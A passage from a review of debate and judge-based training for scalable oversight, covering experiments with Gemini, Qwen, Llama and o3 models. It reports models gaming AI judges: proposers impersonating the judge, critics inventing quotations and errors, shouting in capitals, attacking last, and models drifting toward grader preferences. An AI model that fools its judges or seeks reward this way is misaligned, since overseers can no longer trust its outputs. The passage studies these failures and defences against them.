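After self-play, the debater beat its earlier version, which had only imitated other debaters, 82.5% of the time. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate in debates between copies of the new version than in debates between copies of the earlier one. A consultant trained in a similar way also became more persuasive, winning the judge over in about half of its consultancies, up from 36%, but the judge became no better at telling correct consultants from incorrect ones.

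The trained debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than the earlier version's. The consultant's use of quotations appeared to fall by 70%, though the result was barely statistically significant. The consultant also became repetitive, and 98% of the material it quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first.

What the debaters learned also worked on a different judge, an untrained GPT-4o. Across debaters from different stages of training, win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98. For consultants the correlation was 0.51, which suggests that they had learned more tricks specific to the judge they trained with.

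To find out why debate helped, Arnesen and colleagues varied what the judge read. These are average accuracies across all stages of training:

| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant's case | 68% |
| A consultant's case for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| A consultant's case for each answer, side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of the difference came from seeing a case for both answers. Verdicts were just as accurate when each side gave only one speech and so couldn't reply to the other. When an audience member asked Michael whether debate rewards manipulation, he answered that we have to rely on the other debater to point it out. This experiment gave little evidence that such objections affected the judge.

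Still, having an opponent during training may have discouraged tricks. With one speech per side, a debate looks the same to the judge as two consultants' cases side by side, but in the second half of training the judge's verdicts were more accurate for models trained to debate than for models trained as consultants. The difference from the final consultant was not statistically significant. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that debate training rewards unsupported claims less because they are easier to notice next to a speech with better evidence.

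### Learning the story or learning to quote

The rise in accuracy fits the view that debaters mainly learned to use the story. When a model debates itself, accuracy measures how often the copy defending the correct answer wins. Accuracy would have stayed the same if training had helped both copies equally, so training must have helped the copy defending the correct answer more. But accuracy rose by only 4 points, while the trained model won more than four in five debates against its earlier version. Much of what it learned therefore seems to have been about as useful for defending wrong answers as right ones.

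Quoting more doesn't settle the question either, because a debater might do it to give the judge better evidence or only because it knows that this particular judge likes quotations. The judge had learned partly from the verdicts of Khan and colleagues' human judges, and 81% of the human judges who answered a survey said they relied mostly on quotations.

The published debates contain signs of both. In the debate about the proposal, the trained model quoted several of the man's rehearsed speeches, which are directly relevant to the question. But it also ended a speech with a long passage about him kicking a broken lift door, which has little bearing on either answer and breaks off mid-sentence. One copy accused the other of using a quotation that wasn't in the story, then gave the same words as the correct version. In another debate, a trained debater said in its opening speech that its opponent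 had no evidence, before it could have seen the opponent's speech. We can't tell from a few transcripts how common this was. Researchers could add irrelevant but verified quotations to speeches and check whether those speeches win more often. Any increase would come from the judge's liking for quotations, since the added lines would contain no useful evidence.

The result with GPT-4o makes it less likely that the debaters had merely learned one judge's quirks. But both judges came from OpenAI and may share weaknesses. The high correlation shows that the same versions did well with both judges, but they could still have won by different margins.

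The experimenters assigned each debater an answer, so no debater could learn to choose the true answer because it was easier to defend. In Kenton and colleagues' contest mathematics experiments, which have no hidden text, the proposer gives its own answer.

### Prover-estimator training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models on QuALITY questions with prover-estimator debate, in which a prover breaks an argument into subclaims and an estimator judges how likely each is to be true. More capable AI models checked the final subclaim. Guan and Hou trained the estimator after every batch of debates to bring its probabilities closer to these checks. They trained the prover after every fifth batch, rewarding it for finding subclaims that the estimator had misjudged and for reaching correct answers.

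The incentives failed to teach the prover to find the estimator's mistakes or the estimator to make fewer of them. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%. The prover hardly changed from its starting model, and its average reward was mostly negative. Most of the reported results come from one-billion-parameter models, but versions with three and eight billion showed no clear improvement either. In a sample debate from the three-billion version, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave each subclaim roughly even odds although it could read the story.

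Each problem made the others worse. Incoherent subclaims made the final checks less reliable, which made it harder for the estimator to learn which subclaims were true. The prover's reward then depended largely on chance, so training gave it no consistent signal. The protocol rewarded finding the estimator's mistakes, but these models never got good enough at finding them to learn from the reward.

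Guan and Hou's abstract describes agents that exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but their measurements fit a simpler explanation, that the prover learned almost nothing about either the story or the estimator. They blame a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and how training adjusts a model, though they say small models, short debates and limited computing power probably contributed. Training the eight-billion-parameter model for 120 rounds took four days. They did not test the obfuscated arguments that the protocol was designed to prevent. They suggest first training the estimator alone on clear subclaims until its probabilities are reliable, then training a prover against it.

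## Contest mathematics with Gemini models

Guan and Hou's debaters were too weak to learn much from the game. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained much stronger debaters on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for school students. The problems have almost nothing to do with people, and each has one correct final answer that a program can check. The experiment can therefore show whether debaters whose reward depends on a judge get better at mathematics or only at persuading the judge.

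### The training runs

The debaters were copies of a single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed frozen. Working alone, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The debating model started slightly below that level and soon overtook it. Kenton and colleagues chose this pairing because they think developers may well use each generation of AI systems to judge the training of the next.

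A debate ran as follows.

1. The proposer read a problem, reasoned in private and wrote a solution with a final answer.
2. The critic read the solution, reasoned in private and wrote a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. Longer critiques incurred a penalty.
3. The judge read the exchange and ruled eight times, independently, on whether the final answer was correct. The debaters split the reward in proportion to these verdicts.

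The single-player runs had no critic, and the judge ruled on the solution alone. In another run, a program rewarded the proposer for matching the correct answer, which gives a rough upper limit on how well a proposer rewarded by a judge's verdicts could do. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers only to measure results, except in this run and in two separate tests of the critic.

The judge had to rule on the final answer rather than the reasoning. This was harder than judging prime counting, where one false claim decides the debate. A proposer can make a mistake and still arrive at the right number, so a critic who finds the mistake has not shown that the answer is wrong. The judge may then have to solve the problem alone. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this removes some of debate's theoretical advantage.

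### Measuring whether the judge is fooled

If most answers are correct, a judge that accepts nearly everything will usually be right. Kenton and colleagues therefore scored the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which takes all four possible outcomes into account:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong answers it rejects, FP the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN the number of correct answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

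Suppose a proposer gives 100 answers, 70 of them correct, and the judge accepts 63 of the correct answers and 6 of the wrong ones, for an MCC of 0.69. The proposer then learns to fool the judge, which now accepts 69 of the correct answers and 27 of the wrong ones. The judge's accuracy falls from 87% to 72%, while its MCC falls from 0.69 to 0.20. The proposer's success rate rises from 69% to 96%, though it is no better at mathematics. MCC would also fall if a critic persuaded the judge to reject correct answers.

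Kenton and colleagues count a falling MCC as reward hacking. MCC could also fall because the proposer improves, since it then makes fewer obvious mistakes and the remaining ones are harder to catch. But in that case, accuracy should rise as MCC falls.

### Accuracy with and without a critic

In the single-player runs, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then declined. The judge's MCC fell steadily. With a critic, the reward rose less, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy stayed close to its peak.

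| What decided the proposer's reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| The judge alone | 72.6% |
| The judge after reading a critique | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Kenton and colleagues express the benefit of the critic as a share of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%

Models trained on the correct answers solved 47 more problems per thousand than models trained on the judge's unaided verdicts. Adding a critic reduced this gap by 21 problems per thousand.

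The 45% figure is quite uncertain because the ceiling comes from a single run. If the true ceiling were 75.85%, the lower end of the interval Kenton and colleagues report, the critic would have closed about two-thirds of the gap. They estimate a 99.9% probability that debate reached the higher peak, but say this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

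They consider the stability after the peak more important than the extra two points. A developer who doesn't have the correct answers can't see when accuracy peaks, so can't stop training there. In the single-player runs, the model lost much of the accuracy it had gained when training continued past the peak.

Part of this stability might come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for the debates, so each step changed the model less, and only half of each batch trained the proposer. A single-player run at the same low rate would show how much this contributed. Slower training is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since accuracy in the debates climbed to a higher peak before levelling off.

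Matches between debaters from different stages of training suggest that the critic stopped improving about 25% of the way through, and the proposer about 40%. Kenton and colleagues saw no clear sign of the cycle Irving and colleagues worried about, in which honest debaters lose the skill of catching lies.

### What the proposer learned

Without a critic, the proposer learned to impersonate the judge or an opponent, writing remarks as if they had already approved its answer. Kenton and colleagues found this in about 90% of answers by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all by 60%. The proposer also adopted an authoritative tone, relied on shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

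One example comes from the second half of a single-player run. A boss puts nine letters on a pile, one at a time and in order, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top whenever there is time. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the orders in which the secretary could type the remaining letters after lunch. The proposer reasoned that each of the first seven letters might or might not still be in the pile, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities, and that the secretary would type letter 9 before any of them. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss may deliver it after lunch, when the secretary has already typed some of the others. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and adding up all the cases gives 704.

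Instead of checking its assumption about letter 9, the proposer filled its answer with imagined reactions, writing that Bob (the critic's name in these experiments) could find no flaws and that the judge could follow every step. It added "Easy win" and ended with several half-finished remarks about being rewarded. The judge accepted 128, but in its explanation it placed letter 9 last instead of first, apparently without realising that this changed the proposer's argument. Both orders are possible, which is why 128 is too low.

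An instruction in the prompt to ignore persuasive language was not enough to protect the judge. Over the single-player runs, its written explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, and it tended to repeat the proposer's steps instead of testing them.

Late in these runs, the proposer won more verdicts even though fewer of its answers were correct. Some of its success must therefore have come from knowing, if only by habit, what this judge would accept, so V, the value of judge knowledge, was above zero. It's less clear whether the proposer modeled the judge explicitly. Its prompt told it that a judge, perhaps less capable than itself, would rely entirely on its explanation, and that an opponent would look for errors. The remarks about approval and reward partly echo that prompt, so they may have been just habit.

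When the proposer trained with a critic, its late answers no longer showed the impersonation, though it still relied on shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. This is the clearest evidence so far that an opponent can change which kind of knowledge a debater acquires. Kenton and colleagues don't know why the critic had this effect. The critic might expose the tricks, as the original argument for debate predicts. Or its critiques might make the tricks useless without mentioning them, by keeping the judge's attention on the mathematics, since the judge in these debates went on working through solutions step by step.

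Two less successful experiments suggest that an opponent helps only if it looks for the proposer's mistakes and keeps up as the proposer changes. In the reading experiments, most of the benefit of debate came from showing the judge a case for each answer. Kenton and colleagues tried something similar by showing the judge two solutions from separate attempts and rewarding the one it preferred, but the proposer learned to exploit the judge even faster than in the ordinary single-player runs. The two solutions didn't have to disagree, and neither was written to find mistakes in the other. In preliminary runs, critics that didn't train alongside the proposer were no better than having no critic.

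### What the critic learned

The critic sometimes exposed a subtle error, as the designers of debate hoped it would. In one problem, the proposer had to find the smallest possible value of a product, given three positive numbers. It turned this into a question about when a cubic equation has three positive solutions, but used a condition that is necessary but not sufficient. It answered about 15.86, while the true minimum is about 15.97. In under 100 words, the critic pointed out that at the proposer's value the cubic has only one real solution, so the product could not be that small. The judge then ruled against the proposer. Most people would probably have missed this error, and the critic needed to know some algebra to find it.

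Many of the critic's other critiques did little to help the judge. Late in training, the critic divided its effort between steps that the proposer had skipped and ambiguities in the wording of the problem, such as whether a number was meant to be real or complex. The complaints about wording rarely won a majority of the eight verdicts, but the critic could gain from changing just one. If the proposer is right and would otherwise win all eight, a quibble that changes one verdict raises the critic's reward from 0 to 0.125. Kenton and colleagues averaged the verdicts to smooth the reward, but this also gives the critic an incentive to raise small doubts.

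In most runs, the critic had instructions to act as an "Honest Broker" with a duty to the truth, and to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded anything, because its reward for a concession was usually close to zero. Critics with a more combative prompt ended up behaving the same way.

In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues describe critiques full of bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge reject the solution for its "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". They think this is judge hacking. It was more pronounced with a 150-word limit, where the critic occasionally came to dominate the game, though the proposer's accuracy remained stable.

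Without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by becoming more verbose, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues conclude that, with current models and protocols, judge hacking is "the default outcome" of debate training unless developers restrict the players. Adding an opponent therefore weakened the proposer's incentive to learn about the judge, but it created a new incentive for the critic to do so, and a word limit was needed to contain it.

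Kenton and colleagues attribute part of the critic's advantage to the order of play. The critic sees the solution before it writes, so it can adapt its attack, while the proposer has to prepare for every attack. They see some benefit in this, because the proposer can win only with an overwhelmingly convincing solution. But a solution that convinces this judge may not be correct, and a correct solution that is hard to explain in full may lose.

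### Deploying only the first answer

Kenton and colleagues can tolerate a dishonest critic because they deploy only the proposer's first answer. This works as long as the critic's tricks leave correct answers with a clear advantage. Suppose correct answers would win seven of eight verdicts and wrong ones three. If the critic's tricks take two verdicts away from every answer, correct answers win five and wrong ones win one. The gap is still four verdicts, so training rewards the proposer for learning mathematics as much as before. This may be why its accuracy survived so much bad behaviour from the critic. But if the critic wins every verdict, correct and wrong answers get the same reward, and training no longer favours mathematics. Whether a critic's knowledge of the judge does harm therefore depends on how often its tricks succeed and how evenly they work against correct and wrong answers.

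Some errors take more than the critic's 150-word limit to explain, and Kenton and colleagues worry that a judge who hears only short critiques will miss subtle flaws. A proposer could then learn to make mistakes that are too complicated for the critic to describe in that space. A longer limit would help, but it would also give the critic more opportunity to exploit the judge.

The critic shares its weights with the proposer, so what it learned about the judge also stays in the proposer's weights. Kenton and colleagues mention using separate networks, which would double the memory needed. An approach that needs less memory might come from Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*. When a monitor catches a model cheating in training, they update only a designated set of parameters on that episode, and they remove those parameters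 afterwards. In small models with simple monitors, this could prevent even cheating that the monitors had missed. They developed the method for ordinary training, but a developer might try using it to confine what the critic learns to removable parameters.

### A judge that cannot solve the problems

The standard judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems alone, so it did not always need the debaters. Kenton and colleagues repeated the experiment with the judge's private reasoning switched off and its written response limited to fewer than fifty words. This judge was unlikely to solve the problems alone and had to rely more on what the debaters told it. The researchers also added a version in which the proposer answered the critique before the judge ruled.

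The weakened judge's MCC was most stable when the proposer could reply, less stable with a critique alone, and least stable in the single-player runs. Accuracy followed the same order. With a reply, the proposer was almost as accurate as it had been under the standard judge with a critique alone. A reply had not helped under the standard judge, so the extra round seems to help only when the judge is weak.

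The debaters didn't become more honest in these runs. In the single-player version, the proposer wrote lines such as "The judge is convinced". The critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution or falsely accusing the proposer of misreading the problem, and it easily swayed the judge. When the critic's complaints were valid, they were nearly always about copying errors. When the proposer could reply, it used capital letters and made accusations of its own.

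Even so, in the version with a reply, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics and ruled more reliably. An invented quotation is easy to rebut because the judge has the real text. The reply may therefore have countered bluffs that would work only if the judge didn't check them, while the two sides' rhetoric roughly cancelled out. If so, the protocol made the verdicts more reliable without making either debater less inclined to try to sway the judge. Kenton and colleagues call the result a tentative point in favour of longer debates, but say that the critic's behaviour and the proposer's replies were not what they had hoped for.

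Kenton and colleagues also instructed the debaters to deceive, telling the proposer to solve each problem privately and then present a convincing solution with a wrong answer. At first the proposer obeyed, sometimes so clumsily that it wrote in its solution that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. Training then overrode the instruction, and accuracy climbed to about the same peak as with the normal prompt, with or without a critic. They suggest that solving the problem was an easier way to win than hiding an error. The proposer would not have that option on problems it cannot learn to solve.

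A critic instructed to deceive the weakened judge kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training. The difference between the two roles makes sense, because the proposer usually loses verdicts when it lies, while a critic gains when its lies succeed against a correct solution.

### Recognising an error and getting it across

The critic's reward levelled off early, which could mean that it had reached the limit of its ability to do the mathematics or to convince the judge. To find out which, Kenton and colleagues froze the proposer and trained only the critic, this time using the correct answers.

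In one test, the critic was rewarded for correctly classifying each solution as right or wrong. It learned to do this reasonably well on new problems, so it had the mathematical ability to be a good critic. In the other test, it was rewarded when the standard judge reached the correct verdict, so it had to defend correct solutions and attack wrong ones. Its reward rose only slowly.

The two rewards measure different things, so the scores can't be compared directly. Still, the slow progress shows that an honest critic needs more than the ability to recognise an error to win a debate about it. Like Lechner and colleagues' honest debaters, the critic also has to know which explanation this judge will accept.

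This doesn't show that V was high for an honest critic. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have been too stubborn to change its first impression. If the verdicts were noisy, an explanation that works might exist but take a long time to find through training, and V would then be high. If the judge was stubborn, there might be no such explanation, and no amount of knowledge about the judge would help. Testing many different explanations of the same error, with the judge assessing each one many times, could show which problem was present.

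Kenton and colleagues also think it is harder to learn to persuade a judge of the truth than to point out mistakes or exploit blind spots. This difference favors tricks early in ordinary debate training, where the critic always gains by attacking. The critic can begin to gain from using capital letters within a few updates, but it may need many more to learn to explain a subtle error to a judge who can't follow the algebra.

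### Why knowledge of the judge carries over to new problems

The gap between the proposer's scores on training problems and held-out problems suggests another reason why tricks spread so easily. The proposer scored much higher on training problems when the reward was based on the correct answers, but the gap was much smaller when the judge decided the reward. When Kenton and colleagues repeated the training with a fifth of the problems, the gap widened a lot for the run that used correct answers, but only a little for the single-player run with the judge.

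They conclude that learning to convince or fool a judge generalises more easily than learning to solve mathematics problems. The likely reason is that the judge stays the same while the problems change. A method for counting arrangements is useless for most geometry problems, but a judge swayed by a confident tone in one subject will probably be swayed by it in the other. They offer this explanation as an intuition and say that they don't yet understand the gap.

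Suppose, using invented numbers, that remarks in the judge's voice make the judge 3 percentage points more likely to accept an answer to any problem. A counting technique makes acceptance 30 points more likely but applies to only one problem in twenty, so its average benefit is 1.5 points. Training would then favour the remarks, even though the technique helps ten times as much where it applies. If an opponent reduced the benefit of the remarks to 1 point, training would favour the technique instead.

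More varied problems could reverse it again. If the developer adds other subjects until the technique applies to only one problem in a hundred, its average value drops to 0.3 points, while the remarks are still worth 1 point. The model would have to learn many separate techniques to gain as much as it does from one habit that works on every problem. This complicates Shah's 2021 position that a system learns mainly about its task. Kenton and colleagues warn that a fairly small number of problems on which the judge can be fooled might have an outsized effect.

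The data don't show how much an opponent prevents this. The difference between old and new problems was small in the debates too, which could mean that much of what the debaters learned was also about the judge. But the proposer's reward rose less in the debates, so there was less room for a difference to appear.

Researchers studying reinforcement learning in general expect something similar. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common in a model. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. A simpler model in *Physics of RL* leads to the same hypothesis. In that model, reasoning about reward can be very rare at the start and still dominate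 by the end if the training is varied enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety it needs. Neither result is specific to debate, but developers would want to use debate on many kinds of task, from research summaries to programming. If one judge assessed them all, knowledge of that judge would be useful on every task.

There is some evidence of this tendency in a large model, though not from a study of debate. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) gave checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 false beliefs about which style of code its grader preferred, and opposite beliefs about what its users or developers preferred. On average over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader. When the conflict was between two parties other than the grader, such as users and developers, the model's behaviour changed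 comparatively little over training. Højmark and colleagues explain that following the grader's preferences scores well in many different environments, which is much like Kenton and colleagues' explanation of their own result.

The effect doesn't seem to be universal. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried and failed to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, so the failure doesn't show which part of o3's training was responsible.

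The impersonation and capital letters in Kenton and colleagues' runs could be trained habits or could depend on an explicit model of the judge. Either would carry over to every new problem with the same judge. Højmark and colleagues' method could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could teach one copy of a trained critic that its judge rewards emphatic critiques and another that its judge penalises them. If both copies kept writing in capital letters, the critic would probably have learned a habit.

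## Further mathematics and programming tests with weaker judges

Kenton and colleagues needed a word limit to stop their critic from dominating the game. They compare their work with a smaller experiment from the same year, in which Wells and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-30B to debate the harder problems in MATH, a standard collection of competition questions. The main judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model. Each debater could write up to 768 tokens per turn, or roughly 550 words, so the critic could write more than in Kenton and colleagues' game. The critic also spoke last.

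### Attacks on correct solutions

Wells and colleagues tried two versions of debate. In the shorter one, the judge ruled after a proposal and a critique. In the longer one, the proposer replied and the critic then spoke again. For comparison, they trained one proposer on the judge's verdicts with no critic and another on the correct answers. In both versions of debate, the proposer became more accurate during training. It did better than the proposer trained with the judge alone and worse than the one trained on the correct answers.

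The judge's verdicts, however, became much less accurate in the longer debate after the first 50 training steps, mostly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, for instance by repeating that it fell short of a complete proof. It also learned to "back-stab", as Wells and colleagues call it, by agreeing with the proposer at first and then attacking in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer.

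As in Kenton and colleagues' runs, the proposer probably kept improving because correct solutions still won more often than wrong ones. The training method helped because it ran each problem eight times and scored each solution against the average of the eight, which cancelled out any harm the critic did to all of them equally. The proposer therefore gained by being right, even though the critic was rewarded for finding language that persuaded this particular judge.

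Wells and colleagues mainly blame the rules of the game, which reward the critic only when the judge rejects the proposal and also let it speak last. They suggest penalising the critic heavily when the proposer can show that a critique was baseless, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether changes like these would produce a sound protocol or whether new failures would keep appearing. If the same judge decides which critiques are baseless, the penalty could also teach a proposer to make valid objections look baseless.

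Qwen3-30B, a better judge, also came to reject correct solutions more often, but the increase was slower and smaller.

All of these results come from a single random seed, and Wells and colleagues put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for the version without a critic. Debate's accuracy advantage is therefore weak evidence. The critic's behaviour is better established, because it is clear in the transcripts and appeared with both judges.

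Kenton and colleagues point out that Qwen3-30B had largely mastered these problems before training, and think this led Wells and colleagues to restrict its reasoning. The problems' easiness may also explain some of the critic's behaviour. If most solutions are right, a critic has few real errors to find, so knowing more mathematics can't help it win many debates.

### Speaking last

A critic that speaks last can make claims that nobody answers. It may also benefit if the judge favours whatever it read most recently, as some older language models did. In *Debatrix* (2024), GPT-4 judged debates between four teams and always chose one of the two that spoke in the second half, usually the one that spoke last. One suggested reason is that the last speaker can refute the others without being refuted. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) found that GPT-3.5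 also favoured the side that spoke last.

People may lean the other way, toward the first speaker. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges picked the true side 63% of the time when it spoke first and only 41% when it spoke second. In debates where the experimenters had not tried to trigger a bias, the figures were 75% and 32%. Kovařík and Carey treat a large gap between going first and going second as a warning sign, so by their test these debates would be poor guides to the truth.

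A debater can't work out from a mathematics problem which position in the speaking order is better, so knowing this is purely knowledge of the judge. A critic trained with GPT-4 as the judge would have learned to save its best attack for the end, and might then have done badly using the same tactic with human judges.

If both sides wrote their final statements at the same time, the critic could no longer answer last, but the judge would still read one statement second. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had both sides write simultaneously but always placed the critic's speech after the proposer's. Showing the speeches in random order would stop either role from relying on being read first or second.

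### Errors that many judges accept

If most judges make the same mistakes, a proposer can exploit those mistakes without knowing which judge it faces. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied this with GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. A single model (Qwen3-4B in the main runs) wrote several answers to each problem and judged them without seeing the correct answer. Training then made it more likely to write answers like those it had accepted. This setup is closer to consultancy than to debate because no opponent attacks the answers, although Zhou calls it self-play.

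After two rounds, the judge's pass rate had risen from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the gap between pass rate and accuracy hardly changed and accuracy rose by about three points. The judge's verdicts, not the training method, had therefore caused the gap to widen.

Accuracy was low because Zhou made the model answer in a rigid format that suppressed its reasoning. This left many wrong answers that could be made more convincing. The pass rate can exceed accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers, about 80 points here, and the gap reached 74. When models could reason at length, they were right 76% to 88% of the time before training, and the gap after training was only about 9 to 13 points.

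Zhou then showed the answers to judges that had played no part in the training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Unanimous panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges | 44% | 55% |

Training against a unanimous panel raised the share of wrong answers the panel accepted from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by a judge outside the panel from 56% to 85%. A vote among several judges, which Irving and colleagues suggested, can't correct mistakes that the judges share, and training against all of them at once teaches the model to exploit those mistakes.

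The successful errors contained wrong arithmetic but were neatly laid out, shorter on average than the earlier ones, and free of flattery or capital letters used as padding. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives an example from similar training against separate, frozen judges. Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The model correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and a judge with seven billion parameters accepted the answer.

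A model can produce such errors by learning what a convincing solution looks like, without representing any particular judge. Debaters that keep winning before a new judge may therefore have learned only weaknesses that both judges share. Ruling this out requires a comparison with the correct answers, and Zhou's comparison shows no gain in subject knowledge.

Not every error transfers, though. Wang found that errors learned against the weakest Qwen judge hardly fooled a Llama judge, while those learned against two stronger Qwen judges fooled it to some extent. Perhaps a weak judge has many faults that other judges don't share, and a model finds those first, while most of a stronger judge's remaining faults are common to other judges. If so, a developer who improves the judge might face fewer tricks, but the remaining ones would be more likely to fool other judges too.

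Better judges did keep more of their original tendency to reject wrong answers. With the same small model in training, the smallest Qwen judge lost about 98% of that tendency, the middle one 82% and the largest 37%. Size alone didn't explain the differences, since judges of about the same size from the Llama and OLMo families lost 67% and 85%. The best predictor was how well a judge could tell right answers from wrong ones before training began. Wang found less support for the idea that the outcome depends on how far the judge's ability exceeds the model's, but twelve pairings were too few to settle the question.

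Repeating Zhou's experiment with Gemma 3 12B produced the inflation in only three of five runs. A single run, like that of Wells and colleagues, can therefore make a protocol look safer or more dangerous than it is.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou also found an effective defence, which was to make the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one. The judge then accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, even though the proposed solution stayed in view. It had accepted 71.9% when Zhou only told it to solve the problem independently and to reject an answer when uncertain. This test used 128 problems. The judge could solve 93% of the full test set unaided, so it had the necessary knowledge, but seeing a finished solution had kept it from using it.

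Under this rule, a wrong answer passes only if the judge makes the same mistake, so knowledge of the judge helps little. A proposer that always knew the correct answer would win about 93% of the time. One that also knew the judge's mistakes could win every time, so V would be about seven percentage points.

Zhou also trained a model on verdicts from a judge that solved each problem without seeing the proposed solution. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the model's accuracy stayed about the same, so removing the reward for tricks didn't by itself improve the model's arithmetic.

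Having the judge answer first works as a defence only if the judge can solve the problem and the answers can be matched exactly. In a separate programming test, Zhou picked the solution that the judge rated highest out of 16. Answering first reduced the gap between the judge's approval and the true success rate from 38 to 23 points for an eight-billion-parameter judge. For a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, whose own programs were mostly wrong, it increased the gap from 59 to 64 points. Answering first is therefore least useful on problems that the judge can't solve, which is where debate is most needed. It might still help within a debate if the judge worked out a single disputed step before reading what either side said about it.

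### Programs that survive criticism

In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), Gould, Martin and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment studied what a critic adds. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, gave one-word verdicts, and its probability of answering "yes" was the score. They then simulated choosing the best-scoring of up to 20 solutions, rather than training debaters. The experiment cost about $500 per problem, and the main results cover only 28 problems, ten of them in programming.

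On the programming problems, selecting the solutions that the judge rated highest raised the win rate but lowered accuracy. When the judge read a critique of each solution before scoring it, stronger selection raised accuracy instead, and letting the proposer reply raised it further. On visual puzzles, selection improved accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic. On formal proofs, a critique helped but a reply made results worse, and letting the proposer think for longer worked better than debate.

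Choosing the critiques that worked best on the judge made no measurable difference to the proposer's accuracy, so an ordinary critique seemed to be enough. This appears to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' finding that a critic has to train alongside the proposer, but picking the best of 20 solutions puts much less pressure on the judge than a long training run. Selection can find a trick that happens to work on one problem, but it can't teach the proposer to use one that works on all of them. A fixed critic may be good enough until the proposer learns to get around its critiques, and Arcadia Alignment allow for this possibility.

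On five of the ten programming problems, better-chosen critiques did help, because the stronger ones named an input on which the program failed. One problem involves a random walk that paints every point it visits. In the simplest disputed case, the walk starts in the middle of a line of three points, and the task is to find the average number of moves needed to paint both ends. The first move paints one end, and reaching the other takes four more moves on average. The correct answer is therefore five, but the proposer's formula gave six.

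In a weak critique, the critic also arrived at six, conceded that the formula was right in this case, and argued vaguely that it must fail elsewhere. The judge still gave the proposer a 59% chance of being correct. In a stronger critique, the critic gave the answer as four, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The verdict was correct, and the formula does fail in this case, but the critic's arithmetic was also wrong, and the judge evidently didn't notice. A critic that had learned that the judge misses such errors could attack a correct program with an invented number.

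### Whether the judge checks the critic

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge on programming problems and visual puzzles, again without training. Their critic could agree or disagree with the proposer. In three of the pairs, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with debate than with open consultancy, on a measure that weights recognising correct and incorrect answers equally. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong answers. In the other two pairs, debate made no difference.

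In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims itself. Neither was true of the other two pairs. In one of those, which used OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the correct consultancy verdicts that the researchers reviewed. It did so in only 16% to 31% of the correct debate verdicts, because it tended to summarise what the critic had said. In the successful pairs, judges did their own checking in at least 91% of the correct debate verdicts reviewed. Since the two conditions always occurred together, five pairs can't show which matters more, or whether both simply reflect more capable models.

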